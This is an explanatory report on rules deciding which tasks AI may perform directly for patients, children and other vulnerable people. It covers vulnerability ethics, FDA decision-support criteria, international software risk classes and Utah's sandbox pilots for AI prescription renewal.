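# Which tasks AI may do directly for children, patients and other vulnerable people, and which should go through a professional

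## What does it mean for AI to act directly on a vulnerable person?

AI systems now advise patients, tutor pupils, keep lonely teenagers company and help social workers sort their cases. For each task, someone has to decide whether the system may deal with the person directly or may only assist a doctor, teacher, social worker or other professional who is responsible for the result. Legislatures, regulators, schools, hospitals and AI companies have written rules on this, which are easier to compare once "directly" and "vulnerable" are defined.

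### One prescription, four arrangements

Take a woman who has been on the same dose of sertraline, a common antidepressant, for two years. She feels well, has a week's tablets left and wants more of the same. Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, someone should check that nothing has changed: that she is not pregnant, say, or having suicidal thoughts, and that the drug still works. An AI system could take part in four ways:

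- The AI drafts for a doctor. It summarises her record and suggests a renewal, and the doctor makes the decision and writes the prescription.
- The AI acts after prior review. It questions her, reaches a decision and prepares the prescription, but a doctor checks every one before it takes effect.
- The AI acts with retrospective review. The prescription goes out at once, and a doctor checks all such prescriptions, or a sample of them, afterwards.
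- The AI acts alone. No professional looks at the decision before or after.

Designers can add escalation to any of these, which means the system stops and hands the case to a human when a defined condition arises, such as a mention of suicide.

AI use is professional-mediated when the AI drafts for a professional or when a doctor checks each of its decisions beforehand, because the professional decides what reaches the patient. The use is direct when the output reaches the patient, or takes effect on her, without a professional approving it first. It is still direct if a doctor reads every prescription renewal the next morning. How much that later review protects the patient depends on how fast the harm arrives. A doctor can often cancel a mistaken renewal before the patient opens the new box, but nobody can take back a bad answer to someone who has just typed that she wants to die.

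Drafting and prior review both leave the doctor in charge. With a draft, the doctor still has to work out what the patient needs, whereas a doctor reviewing a finished decision has to find a reason to overturn it, perhaps dozens of times an hour. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag. It can affect doctors doing either task, but probably affects those reviewing finished decisions more.

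A service can also move from one arrangement to another. Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, plans to start a pilot in Utah by the end of 2026 in which AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, according to Constantin's *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (2026). The pilot begins with prior review and moves to retrospective review if the reviewing professionals accept a high enough share of the AI system's decisions. It ends with a monthly audit of a random 5 to 10 percent of renewals, according to Pennic's *Legion Health Raises $17M to Expand AI-Native Psychiatric Care and Northstar Platform* (2026). At least 90 percent of renewals would then go out without a professional ever reading them, which is close to the AI acting alone.

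Each output of an AI service should be classified separately, because a single service can act on a person both directly and through a professional. Under prior review, a doctor sees the prescription before it takes effect, so the prescription is mediated. But the patient may already have spent five minutes answering the system's questions and reading its replies, and that conversation is direct.

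Some rules instead distinguish back-office tasks, which happen out of the person's sight (notes, scheduling, summaries), from frontline tasks, which happen in contact with the person (advising, treating, teaching, comforting). This distinction often matches the one between mediated and direct use, but not always. If a child-protection agency runs software over its files to give each family a risk score, the task is back-office because no family ever deals with the software. But if a high score automatically opens an investigation, the output affects the family without anyone's approval, so the use is direct. If a social worker reads the score and then decides, the use is mediated, although she may have made up her mind from the score before opening the file. Even a visit summary can change a patient's treatment if it leaves out the remark about side effects. A frontline task can also involve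 no direct use, as when a teacher has an AI system write a reading exercise, checks it and hands it out.

### Who is vulnerable, and to what

A vulnerable person is, roughly, someone less able than most people to spot, refuse or recover from a harmful act because of age, illness, disability, dependence or circumstance. Bioethicists and philosophers disagree about how to make this definition more precise, and the disagreement affects who gets protection. Three examples to keep in mind are a 16-year-old, a healthy man in a sudden personal crisis, and a woman with dementia.

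The simplest approach is to list vulnerable groups. The Belmont Report, a US national commission's 1979 statement on research ethics, named racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and the institutionalised. Most modern lists would include the 16-year-old and the woman with dementia, but none would include the man, who has no diagnosis and was an ordinary customer last month. Such a list also groups the 16-year-old with six-year-olds. But a company or clerk can apply it using only a date of birth or a medical record, which makes it far easier to use than any other account.

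*Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) recounts two opposing criticisms of lists of vulnerable groups. Some critics find the lists too narrow because they focus mainly on whether a person can give informed consent, and better consent does not make a dangerous study safer or remove a researcher's conflict of interest. Others find them too broad because they grew to include nearly everyone, so the label no longer identified anyone's particular needs. The label also invites paternalism. It can keep children, pregnant women and people with mental illness out of research altogether, which leaves doctors knowing less about how to treat them. *Shared decision making in mental health* adds that a single label for everyone with a mental illness hides how much their ability to make decisions varies, so others come to see them as unable to make any. A flat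 ban on AI for a listed group would likewise prevent anyone from finding out whether the tool helps that group.

Florencia Luna, a bioethicist at the Latin American social science school FLACSO, proposed thinking of vulnerability as layers instead of labels. In a podcast interview, Just Emergencies' *Vulnerability as Layers* (2021), she explains that being a woman does not make someone vulnerable, but having an unwanted pregnancy in a country that forbids her to end it adds a layer of vulnerability. (She was speaking of Argentina before its abortion law changed in December 2020.) A layer is a disposition, so it does harm only when something triggers it. For health workers in the pandemic, the trigger was working a shift without proper protective equipment. Some layers also cascade, meaning that they lead to others. Luna would have policymakers identify the layers, rank them by harm and probability,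 look for the triggers, and then remove or reduce what they can while helping people protect themselves.

On this account the man in crisis is vulnerable, perhaps more so this week than either of the others, but he may not be in two months. The 16-year-old's age is one layer, and a fairly minor one by itself. If she also has an eating disorder and nobody to talk to, a late-night conversation about dieting could be the trigger. A missed dose might leave the woman with dementia more confused, which might lead her to miss more doses. According to *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare*, the German Ethics Council took a similar view during the pandemic, that no group is vulnerable by nature and people become so in particular social, economic or environmental conditions.

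If vulnerability comes in layers, rules for AI should depend on a person's circumstances rather than the group they belong to. Escalation works this way when a renewal system hands over to a professional any patient who reports suicidal thoughts or a pregnancy. But someone has to detect these triggers. Luna says that "you have to do the difficult work of thinking" through each situation, and a legislature can't do that for millions of users. An AI company could try, but only by collecting a great deal of intimate information about them.

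Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds sorted vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes with having a body and needing other people, and it varies with age, health and disability. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, like a flood or a lost job. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abuse and oppression, or from a remedy that makes matters worse. In *Vulnerability*, a review of their 2014 edited book, Tronto also describes their distinction between dispositional vulnerability, which is potential, and occurrent vulnerability, which is already present. Most adults could end up in the position of the man in crisis, but his vulnerability is occurrent. The 16-year-old's vulnerability is partly inherent, and it shrinks as she grows up. The woman with dementia has an inherent vulnerability that will not shrink, a situational one if she lives alone, and a pathogenic one if her carer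 mistreats her.

Luna borrowed the idea of cascades from this work but rejects the taxonomy, because she thinks vulnerability changes too much for fixed categories. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, a case study of researchers leaving psychiatric inpatients out of genetic studies, likewise warns that ethics committees may use the categories as a checklist and look no further. That worry seems fair, but the pathogenic category is still the most useful idea in this literature for anyone writing rules on AI, because it applies to protective measures as well as to the dangers they are meant to prevent. The three philosophers' own example is the Australian government's 2007 emergency intervention in Aboriginal communities of the Northern Territory, whose stated purpose was to protect children from sexual abuse. They argue that it equated being at risk with being incompetent, and so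 made people more vulnerable. A chatbot that comforts a lonely teenager but leaves her lonelier would be pathogenic in this sense. A ban might be too, because the Utah Office of AI Policy estimates that up to 500,000 of the state's residents lack adequate behavioural healthcare, and if a rule sends all of them to a clinician, some will get no help.

The woman with dementia also risks being thought less capable than she is. The disability scholar Jackie Leach Scully writes in the 2014 book that non-disabled people tend to assume a real weakness in one part of a disabled person's life extends to all of it. A woman who can no longer manage her bank account may still be able to choose her music or say that she doesn't want a bath now. If designers or carers route all her dealings with an AI system through someone else, they take those choices from her too.

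This leaves open who owes the protection. In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (1985) argued that special duties come from the other person's vulnerability. Most people would say instead that they come from commitments, so that a doctor has duties to a patient because she took him on. On Goodin's account, a person is always vulnerable to a particular agent and to a particular harm, and the more that agent can affect her interests, the greater the agent's responsibility to protect them. Children are the clearest case. A society may choose who looks after them, usually the parents, but the duties "flow fundamentally from the child's special vulnerabilities", in a passage that *Parental Responsibility* quotes.

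Goodin was writing about people and welfare states. Applied to AI, his principle gives whoever controls the system a duty to the user in proportion to how much the user depends on it, and a disclaimer in the terms of service would not remove that duty. If the 16-year-old confides only in a chatbot, its operator owes her a good deal. If the man in crisis turns to an AI system at three in the morning because nothing else is open, its operator owes him something too, though neither of them planned it. The woman with dementia may never have agreed to the reminder system her family installed, but she depends on it, so whoever controls it has a duty to her as well.

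There are two serious objections to Goodin's view. He held that only the need and the capacity to meet it matter, not the history of the relationship. The philosopher Eva Kittay replied that how someone came to depend on another affects who should answer for that dependence and how. She seems right about a company that designed its product to make teenagers attached to it, which owes them more than a bystander with the same power to help. Rogers and colleagues object that a principle of protection doesn't account for autonomy, and so leads back to the paternalism of the lists. They would add a duty to support the person's ability to make their own decisions where possible.

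### What a professional adds

Goodin thought that the professions supported his argument. *Professional Responsibilities*, a summary of that argument, gives three signs that a professional and a client are bound by more than a contract: they have little freedom to negotiate terms, the professional must respond in an emergency, and a therapist who wants to end treatment must give notice and allow the patient time to find someone else. The client comes for something basic, such as health or schooling, lacks the knowledge to judge what he gets, and usually can't replace the professional as easily as the professional can replace him. *Understanding the duty to care* (Blog of the APA, 2024) describes the relationships between doctor and patient and between teacher and student as necessarily unequal, so the question is how to divide power and responsibility fairly within them.

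A responsible professional is someone with a licence, a duty of care or a statutory role who is accountable for what is done to the vulnerable person.

Of the things a professional brings, AI systems can most obviously match competence, at least on some tasks, and this can be measured. A professional doesn't always know the person better than software does. A family doctor may notice that a patient who says she is fine is not, but a remote doctor working through a queue has never met her, and software with two years of her records may have more to go on. A duty of care binds someone to put the patient's interests first and not to abandon her halfway. The company behind an AI system may owe such a duty, but the software can't. A doctor can also be held liable, since she can lose her licence and a patient can sue her. Utah's agreement with Legion suspends some enforcement of the licensing rules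 but leaves the patient's legal remedies in place, so an injured patient could still go to court even if no doctor had approved the prescription renewal.

A person can provide some of these four without the others. The sister of the man in crisis knows him well but has no licence. The doctor with the queue provides a licence and somebody to sue, but perhaps little else. If lawmakers require a professional's approval without saying which of the four they want, they may get only a signature.

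### The kinds of rule

Five kinds of rules bear on these questions. Medical-device law covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. In the United States, it exempts some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives information or recommendations for decisions about a patient's care. Licensing law reserves certain acts for qualified people. Nevada, for example, forbids AI systems to provide mental healthcare but lets human providers use them for administration if they review the output, with fines of up to $15,000, according to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. A state can also relax such law through a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator suspends named rules for one product, for a limited time and under supervision. Utah did this for prescriptions, which state and federal law otherwise bar AI from handling, according to the Associated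 Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Child-safety law puts duties on services that minors use, including companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship. Each law defines these chatbots a little differently. Public-service rules set out what teachers, social workers and their managers may delegate to software and what they must decide themselves. Company policies set out what an AI developer lets its own models and its customers do, and they apply even where no legislature has yet acted.

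## When must medical software go through a clinician?

In the United States, software that suggests a treatment can avoid regulation as a medical device if it makes the suggestion to a doctor, but not if it makes it to the patient. A company may still sell patients software that diagnoses or treats them, but it must meet the requirements for devices, which often include giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the product is safe and effective before selling it. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to send the output to a clinician instead, since they may then avoid these requirements.

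Congress created the exemption in 2016, as section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software must meet four criteria to qualify, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January. It is guidance, so it doesn't bind the FDA or companies, though few companies would want to risk a court case by departing from it.

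### The four criteria

Under the first criterion, exempt software can't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. A pattern means repeated measurements, so the software may use a single blood glucose result from a laboratory but not a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor. It may also summarise a radiologist's report on a scan, but software that analyses the scan itself is a device.

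Under the second criterion, the software must display, analyse or print medical information. The information can be about the patient, such as symptoms, test results or a discharge summary, or general, such as clinical guidelines and published studies. The FDA means the sort of information that clinicians discuss with each other or with a patient when making a decision, and it expects accepted sources to support the information's relevance.

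The third criterion requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional, which the FDA defines as anyone licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. Nurses, pharmacists, psychologists and clinical social workers all qualify, but a patient's daughter or an unlicensed care assistant does not. The software may offer the professional a list of options, even a ranked one, but must not replace or direct their judgement.

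The fourth criterion is that the professional must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement. The FDA recommends that developers state which patients the software is for and what information it uses, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and have the software show when data is missing.

Two of the FDA's examples show how demanding this can be. One program ranks cancer drugs for a clinician, using results from a database of clinical studies. It qualifies because it supplies the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so the clinician can find out where the ranking came from. A similar program that ranks depression treatments for a clinician is a device because it doesn't supply the reports or identify the best-matching studies.

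### The same recommendation, sent to the patient

Another of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a treatment plan, including medication, for someone with cognitive impairment. If a doctor reviews, revises and finalises the plan, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements. If the software sent the same plan to the patient's daughter, the FDA could regulate it in full, because the agency holds that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. The exemption depends on whether the reader can check the medical reasoning, so it wouldn't apply even if the daughter knew the patient far better than the doctor did.

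Many health apps for patients reach the market without FDA review. Some fall under enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA considers a product a medical device, or possibly one, but chooses not to enforce the requirements for devices. Its policy on mobile medical applications applies this discretion to apps that help people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition practise coping skills, and to symptom checklists that list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. Companies have no lasting right to avoid the requirements, because the FDA can decide to enforce them later.

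An earlier draft of the FDA's decision-support guidance covered software for patients and caregivers and set out a category of devices that the agency would not actively regulate. The final 2022 text dropped both, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) concluded that the FDA had given developers more of the responsibility for approaching the agency about their products. The 2026 guidance relaxed the treatment of some software for clinicians, but for patient software it mostly refers developers to existing policies. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that one of the documents the guidance lists, on the clinical evaluation of software, has the same title as a guidance the FDA had withdrawn three weeks earlier.

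Other apps rely on the general wellness policy, under which the FDA doesn't regulate low-risk products intended only to encourage a healthy life. The agency also revised this policy on 6 January 2026. Features that imply diagnosis or medical management still disqualify a product, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026). An app that offers to help with stress can therefore count as a wellness product, while one that offers to treat depression is a device, even if the same person would use either.

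The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a disagreement about this boundary at a public meeting of the committee. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at the company Slingshot AI, said that its chatbot Ash, which supports people with stress and relationship problems, could remain a low-risk wellness product. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the health research group NCHR, answered that the categories overlap and that vulnerable users may move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Her point is a serious one for the wellness policy, because the company states the intended use once, but a user in crisis may have downloaded the app a month earlier, when he was only stressed.

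### Why urgency changes the answer

Even when the reader is a clinician, the FDA takes a different view of software for urgent decisions. Its guidance pairs examples that are nearly identical except for the time available:

- Software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, escapes enforcement. If it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that the FDA intends to oversee.
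- Software that directs patients with chronic low back pain to conservative treatment or a surgical specialist escapes too. If it does the same for acute back pain after an injury, when someone may need treatment immediately, the FDA intends to oversee it.

To review a recommendation independently, a clinician has to check what it was based on, compare it with what she knows about the patient and consider what else might be wrong. She has time to do this for a patient whose back has hurt for a year, but if the patient may have a spinal injury, she may only have time to accept the recommendation or ignore it. The FDA also says that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It therefore treats software that detects sepsis or stroke and alerts a clinician as a device, even though a professional receives every alert.

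The 29 January version deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third criterion, so urgency now matters mainly because it prevents independent review.

The larger change since 2022 concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, a specific output or directive failed the third criterion, so software had to offer the clinician options. When only one treatment made sense, a developer might have had to add alternatives that no doctor should choose. The FDA reads the law the same way in its 2026 guidance, but says it won't enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. For example, a program may now name one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

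This is a sensible fix, but the developer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate. Doctors are also probably more likely to accept a single answer without thinking, whereas a list at least reminds them that there is a choice.

### Ranking software by risk

In a 2014 document known as N12, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, sorted medical software into risk categories from I (lowest) to IV (highest). The category depends on how much the software's output contributes to a decision and how serious the patient's condition is, rather than on whether a professional reads the output.

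| Patient's situation or condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

An output drives clinical management when it guides the next test or treatment, for example by sorting patients by urgency. It informs clinical management when it only sets out options or gathers information, without prompting immediate action.

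The target population's vulnerability helps determine which row applies. N12 lists a population that is "fragile with respect to the disease or condition" as one mark of a critical situation, with children and high-risk groups as examples. A serious situation requires a population that isn't fragile. Software that guides the next step in treating a moderate, curable illness would therefore be in category II for most adults, but in category III for children who are fragile with respect to that illness. The phrase resembles Goodin's idea that vulnerability is always to a particular harm, and it allows a 16-year-old to count as fragile with respect to one illness and not another. In practice, a company that sees "pediatrics" among the examples may treat every child as fragile.

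N12 also moves software up from serious to critical if lay people use it without support from a specialised professional. Applying both adjustments has the same effect as applying one, because critical is already the top row. Such software therefore gets the same category whether a child or an adult uses it alone, which seems wrong.

In N81, its 2025 successor document, the forum asks manufacturers to describe the software more fully, including its purpose, users, intended patients and setting, as a basis for working out its particular risks. The FDA's guidance refers readers to N12 for more on risk, but a low N12 category doesn't exempt software from American law.

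The European Union also ranks software by the harm that a wrong decision could do. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in at least class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. EU guidance matches category IV in the IMDRF table to class III, category III to class IIb, and the rest to class IIa. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any product in class IIa or above before the company can sell it.

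The EU's Rule 11 makes no exception for software addressed to clinicians. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction alerts for professionals among its examples of software that can be exempt. In the 2017 Snitem case, decided under the EU's previous device law, the Court of Justice held that prescribing software is a medical device if it checks a patient's own data for interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. A European company therefore gains much less than an American one by sending its software's output to a doctor. The EU regulation has extra safety requirements for devices that lay people use, in addition to the assessment that software for doctors also has to pass.

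### Generative AI that talks to patients

A chatbot that treats depression would be a device under the American rule, so a company could in principle get permission to sell one. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. On 6 November it asked its advisory committee, whose advice isn't binding, what it should require of such a device. The agency's questions covered scenarios with progressively less professional involvement.

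The first case was a therapy program that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who isn't seeing a therapist. Members thought it could shorten waits and extend care to more people, but they worried that it would miss signs of danger or give unsafe advice, and that its behaviour would change with updates. They wanted trials with a better comparison group than people on a waiting list, a count of the safety events it missed, and testing in stages, starting under clinician oversight.

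The FDA then asked about selling the program over the counter. For people with an existing diagnosis, members would consider this only in mild cases, with evidence as strong as for supervised use and a reliable way to verify the diagnosis. They thought the risk would be substantially greater if the program also made the diagnosis, because it would have to rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts, which they said AI systems could not reliably do. They were judging the systems of late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Members saw the greatest risk in a program that would diagnose and treat several mood-related conditions by itself.

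For patients aged 21 or under, the committee wanted continuous clinician oversight even for a prescribed program, along with large trials in children and strict limits on use. Members were very uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous use by this group, and worried that poorly served children might get software while others got clinicians. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth built the therapy chatbot Therabot, had warned the meeting against rules that allow only prescription products. He pointed out that many people already use unregulated chatbots for support, and that a prescription requirement doesn't address the use of those chatbots.

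By the autumn of 2026, the FDA still had not issued rules specific to generative AI devices. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. UpDoc, an FDA-cleared product, comes close. It talks to patients through a voice agent, though in a limited role, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes*.

The FDA has let some AI therapy reach patients without authorisation, through a pilot called TEMPO. The pilot covers digital devices for certain chronic conditions, used with a new Medicare payment model. The agency may choose not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation while companies collect data on how their devices perform. By 21 August 2026 it had chosen four companies, two of them in mental health, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. SonderMind's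 app is for adults aged 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety who are also having therapy or taking medication. People with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania or post-traumatic stress disorder should not use it, according to MedTech Dive.

The other company, Limbic, goes further by having an AI voice agent phone Medicare patients with depression or anxiety and conduct 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. A clinician oversees the service but cannot approve each sentence of a live call before the patient hears it, so this is direct use.

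In presentation slides about the pilot, the FDA said it would look for devices that pose no potential for serious risk and that patients use alongside outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. So the agency is prepared to let a professional supervise the treatment as a whole without reviewing each output. But the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency hasn't yet evaluated whether the selected devices work for their purposes in the pilot. Patients are receiving the treatment while the companies gather that evidence.

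The agency's longer-term plans are less definite. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on assessing generative AI by what the software does, from providing information to acting autonomously, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. This is close to the IMDRF table. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper leaves open which software counts as a device and how much evidence each level of risk would require. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards.

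The paper proposes testing devices partly by their competencies (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Hundreds of comments had arrived by November, when Reuter (2026) surveyed them in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* Covington's lawyers think formal policy could take months or years. Whatever that policy contains, only Congress can extend the exemption for professionals' software to software for patients, because the exemption is in the statute. States can waive their own licensing rules for AI prescribing, but not federal device law.

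### Is the FDA too strict, or too trusting?

Companies and their lawyers have long complained that the FDA keeps useful tools from clinicians. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) objected that the agency had added conditions to the third criterion that are not in the statute. Senator Bill Cassidy made a similar objection in April 2024, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the revisions of January 2026 would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency made them without inviting public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) described as unusual for changes that were more than minor.

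It is hard to know how many good tools the 2022 text held back, because products that nobody built leave little trace. The new policy on single recommendations resolves much of the complaint about clinicians' software. Patients now have a better case, because most of the relief went to software for people with medical training. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay access to beneficial tools, and people with no clinician to see would lose the most from such a delay. This supports faster authorisation for tools that work, but only weakly supports extending the exemption to patients, who usually can't tell a sound recommendation from a plausible mistake.

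The opposite objection, that the FDA trusts a clinician's review without measuring it, is harder to answer. The fourth criterion is that the developer intends the clinician to be able to review the recommendation. The FDA looks mainly at what the software and its labelling disclose, and its qualifying examples assume a professional with "sufficient time and training". The developer decides whether its own product meets the criterion, and if it decides that it does, it need not submit the product for review. The guidance cites one paper on automation bias, a 2004 conference paper about time-critical systems. But a doctor with forty routine recommendations to review in an afternoon also has very little time for each. Language models add a further difficulty, because the reasons they give, even when they cite a guideline, may not be what produced the recommendation.

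The FDA has some protection against this. The disclosures are worth having because a clinician can't check a recommendation without knowing its basis. The health secretary can also remove the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But whether clinicians catch mistakes in practice still has to be tested in experiments. A member of the advisory committee asked how regulators could stop companies from meeting a requirement for human oversight with too few staff. Chase Chick, whose company runs an app with licensed counsellors on call, replied that rules must require enough professionals for the number of users.

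The guidance already notes that some developers may need usability testing to show that their software allows independent review. The FDA could ask them to include wrong recommendations in those tests and report how many the clinicians caught. This would probably cost far less than a full device review, and it would measure how well clinicians can review the software's recommendations independently, which is the ability that justifies the exemption.

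## When may an AI prescribe or treat without a doctor's prior approval?

Federal law governs which medical software a company may sell, but the states mostly decide who may prescribe. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce announced what it called the country's first state-approved programme in which an AI system can legally take part in renewing prescriptions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Like Legion Health's planned pilot, it starts with prior review by doctors, which the state may relax if the AI does well enough.

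### How a company gets permission

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the regulatory sandbox that makes this possible. A company applies by describing its product, the state rules that obstruct it and the relief it wants. The office's questions for health companies in *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* include which vulnerable groups could use the product and how the company would return to an earlier phase if results got worse.

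The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the next steps. The office assesses the product's risk, and outside clinicians review the proposal. A working group of the state medical board, which began in 2026, also comments. The company then revises its plan, usually several times. The office and the head of the agency that regulates the field, most often the Division of Professional Licensing, must both sign the final plan. In October, the state announced that outside evaluators will also assess new applicants (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

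Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), a first agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, each time by 12 months. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

Utah's contract with Doctronic, an AI health company, shows most clearly which rules the state waives. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title still calls it a draft (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). In the contract, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce the rules against unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI authorises a prescription renewal. The contract also relaxes parts of telehealth law.

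Every prescription still carries a licensed doctor's name, but the division promises not to pursue that doctor for unprofessional conduct if she only acted as the named prescriber and did not deal with the patient. Once prior review ends, she may never have read the prescription, and the state won't act against her licence for that. The office tells the public that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the contract.

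Patients keep their right to sue, and the office requires companies to carry malpractice insurance or set aside their own funds to cover claims. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) pointed out in March that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The office now says its contracts forbid such broad disclaimers. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) praises the sandbox for settling responsibility in advance, since a pharmacist who filled an AI-authorised renewal elsewhere might be breaking the law. This helps pharmacists and named doctors, but for patients it means that most of the accountability now rests with the company and its insurer.

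### Which tasks the state will test

The office's rule is to be more cautious when a wrong answer could do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. So far it has excluded controlled substances, emergencies and patients in unstable condition. It has not ruled out any use permanently, but it wants more evidence for riskier ones.

This is a good rule, and it fills a gap in the international regulators' risk table, which doesn't rank harms by how easily they can be reversed. But it is harder to apply than it looks, because refusing a renewal can also do harm. A mistaken renewal of a blood thinner may cause bleeding, but a patient who wrongly goes without it may have a stroke. The office says it scores proposals against a rubric for clinical AI, but the questions it publishes for applicants have no points or weights, so an outsider can't tell how it would rank a blood thinner against an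 acne cream.

According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the sandbox's first agreements were with ElizaChat, which has a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which has software that helps diagnose certain dental conditions. Utah has since approved five pilots in which an AI system renews prescriptions or takes a patient through diagnosis and treatment.

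| Pilot | What the AI may do | What it may not do | When a human takes over | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days | Start or change treatment; renew controlled substances | Conflicting information, complex cases, possible drug-related problems, or a request from the patient or pharmacist | First 250 patients beforehand (now 250 prescriptions per medication group); next 1,000 patients afterwards; then 5–10 percent monthly |
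| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants | Start or change treatment; renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics | Suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania, pregnancy, or the patient's request | First 250 requests beforehand; next 1,000 afterwards; then a monthly random sample |
| August AI | Renew routine prescriptions | Start or change treatment; renew controlled substances | As in the other renewal pilots, complex or conflicting cases and possible drug-related problems | All renewals beforehand at first; lighter review once it meets its benchmarks |
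| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams or gels | Treat under-18s, severe acne, or pregnant or breastfeeding patients; prescribe oral drugs | Any excluded condition, or the patient's request | First 100 patients beforehand; next 500 afterwards; then a sample |
| Expect Fitness | Assess adult women, screen symptoms and plan pelvic-floor exercises | Go beyond conservative physical therapy | Worsening symptoms, a safety concern, or the patient's request | Human oversight at launch; lighter later |

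In the renewal pilots, the AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. With Doctronic, a patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The AI checks a national pharmacy database and refers the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks why she takes the drug, whether it works and whether it has side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies and recent tests. According to Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI*, the state chose to test renewals first partly because they take up so much of doctors' time and carry a lower clinical risk.

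Nolla's system makes the initial treatment decision itself, using photographs of the face and structured answers, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The office requires at least 95 percent agreement between the AI and doctors, and no missed reason to stop, before review can take place after the prescription instead of before it. This agreement threshold is lower than Legion's for renewals, although starting a treatment usually takes more judgement than continuing one. The harm rule probably explains the difference, because the wrong acne cream tends to cause no more than sore skin and a month's delay.

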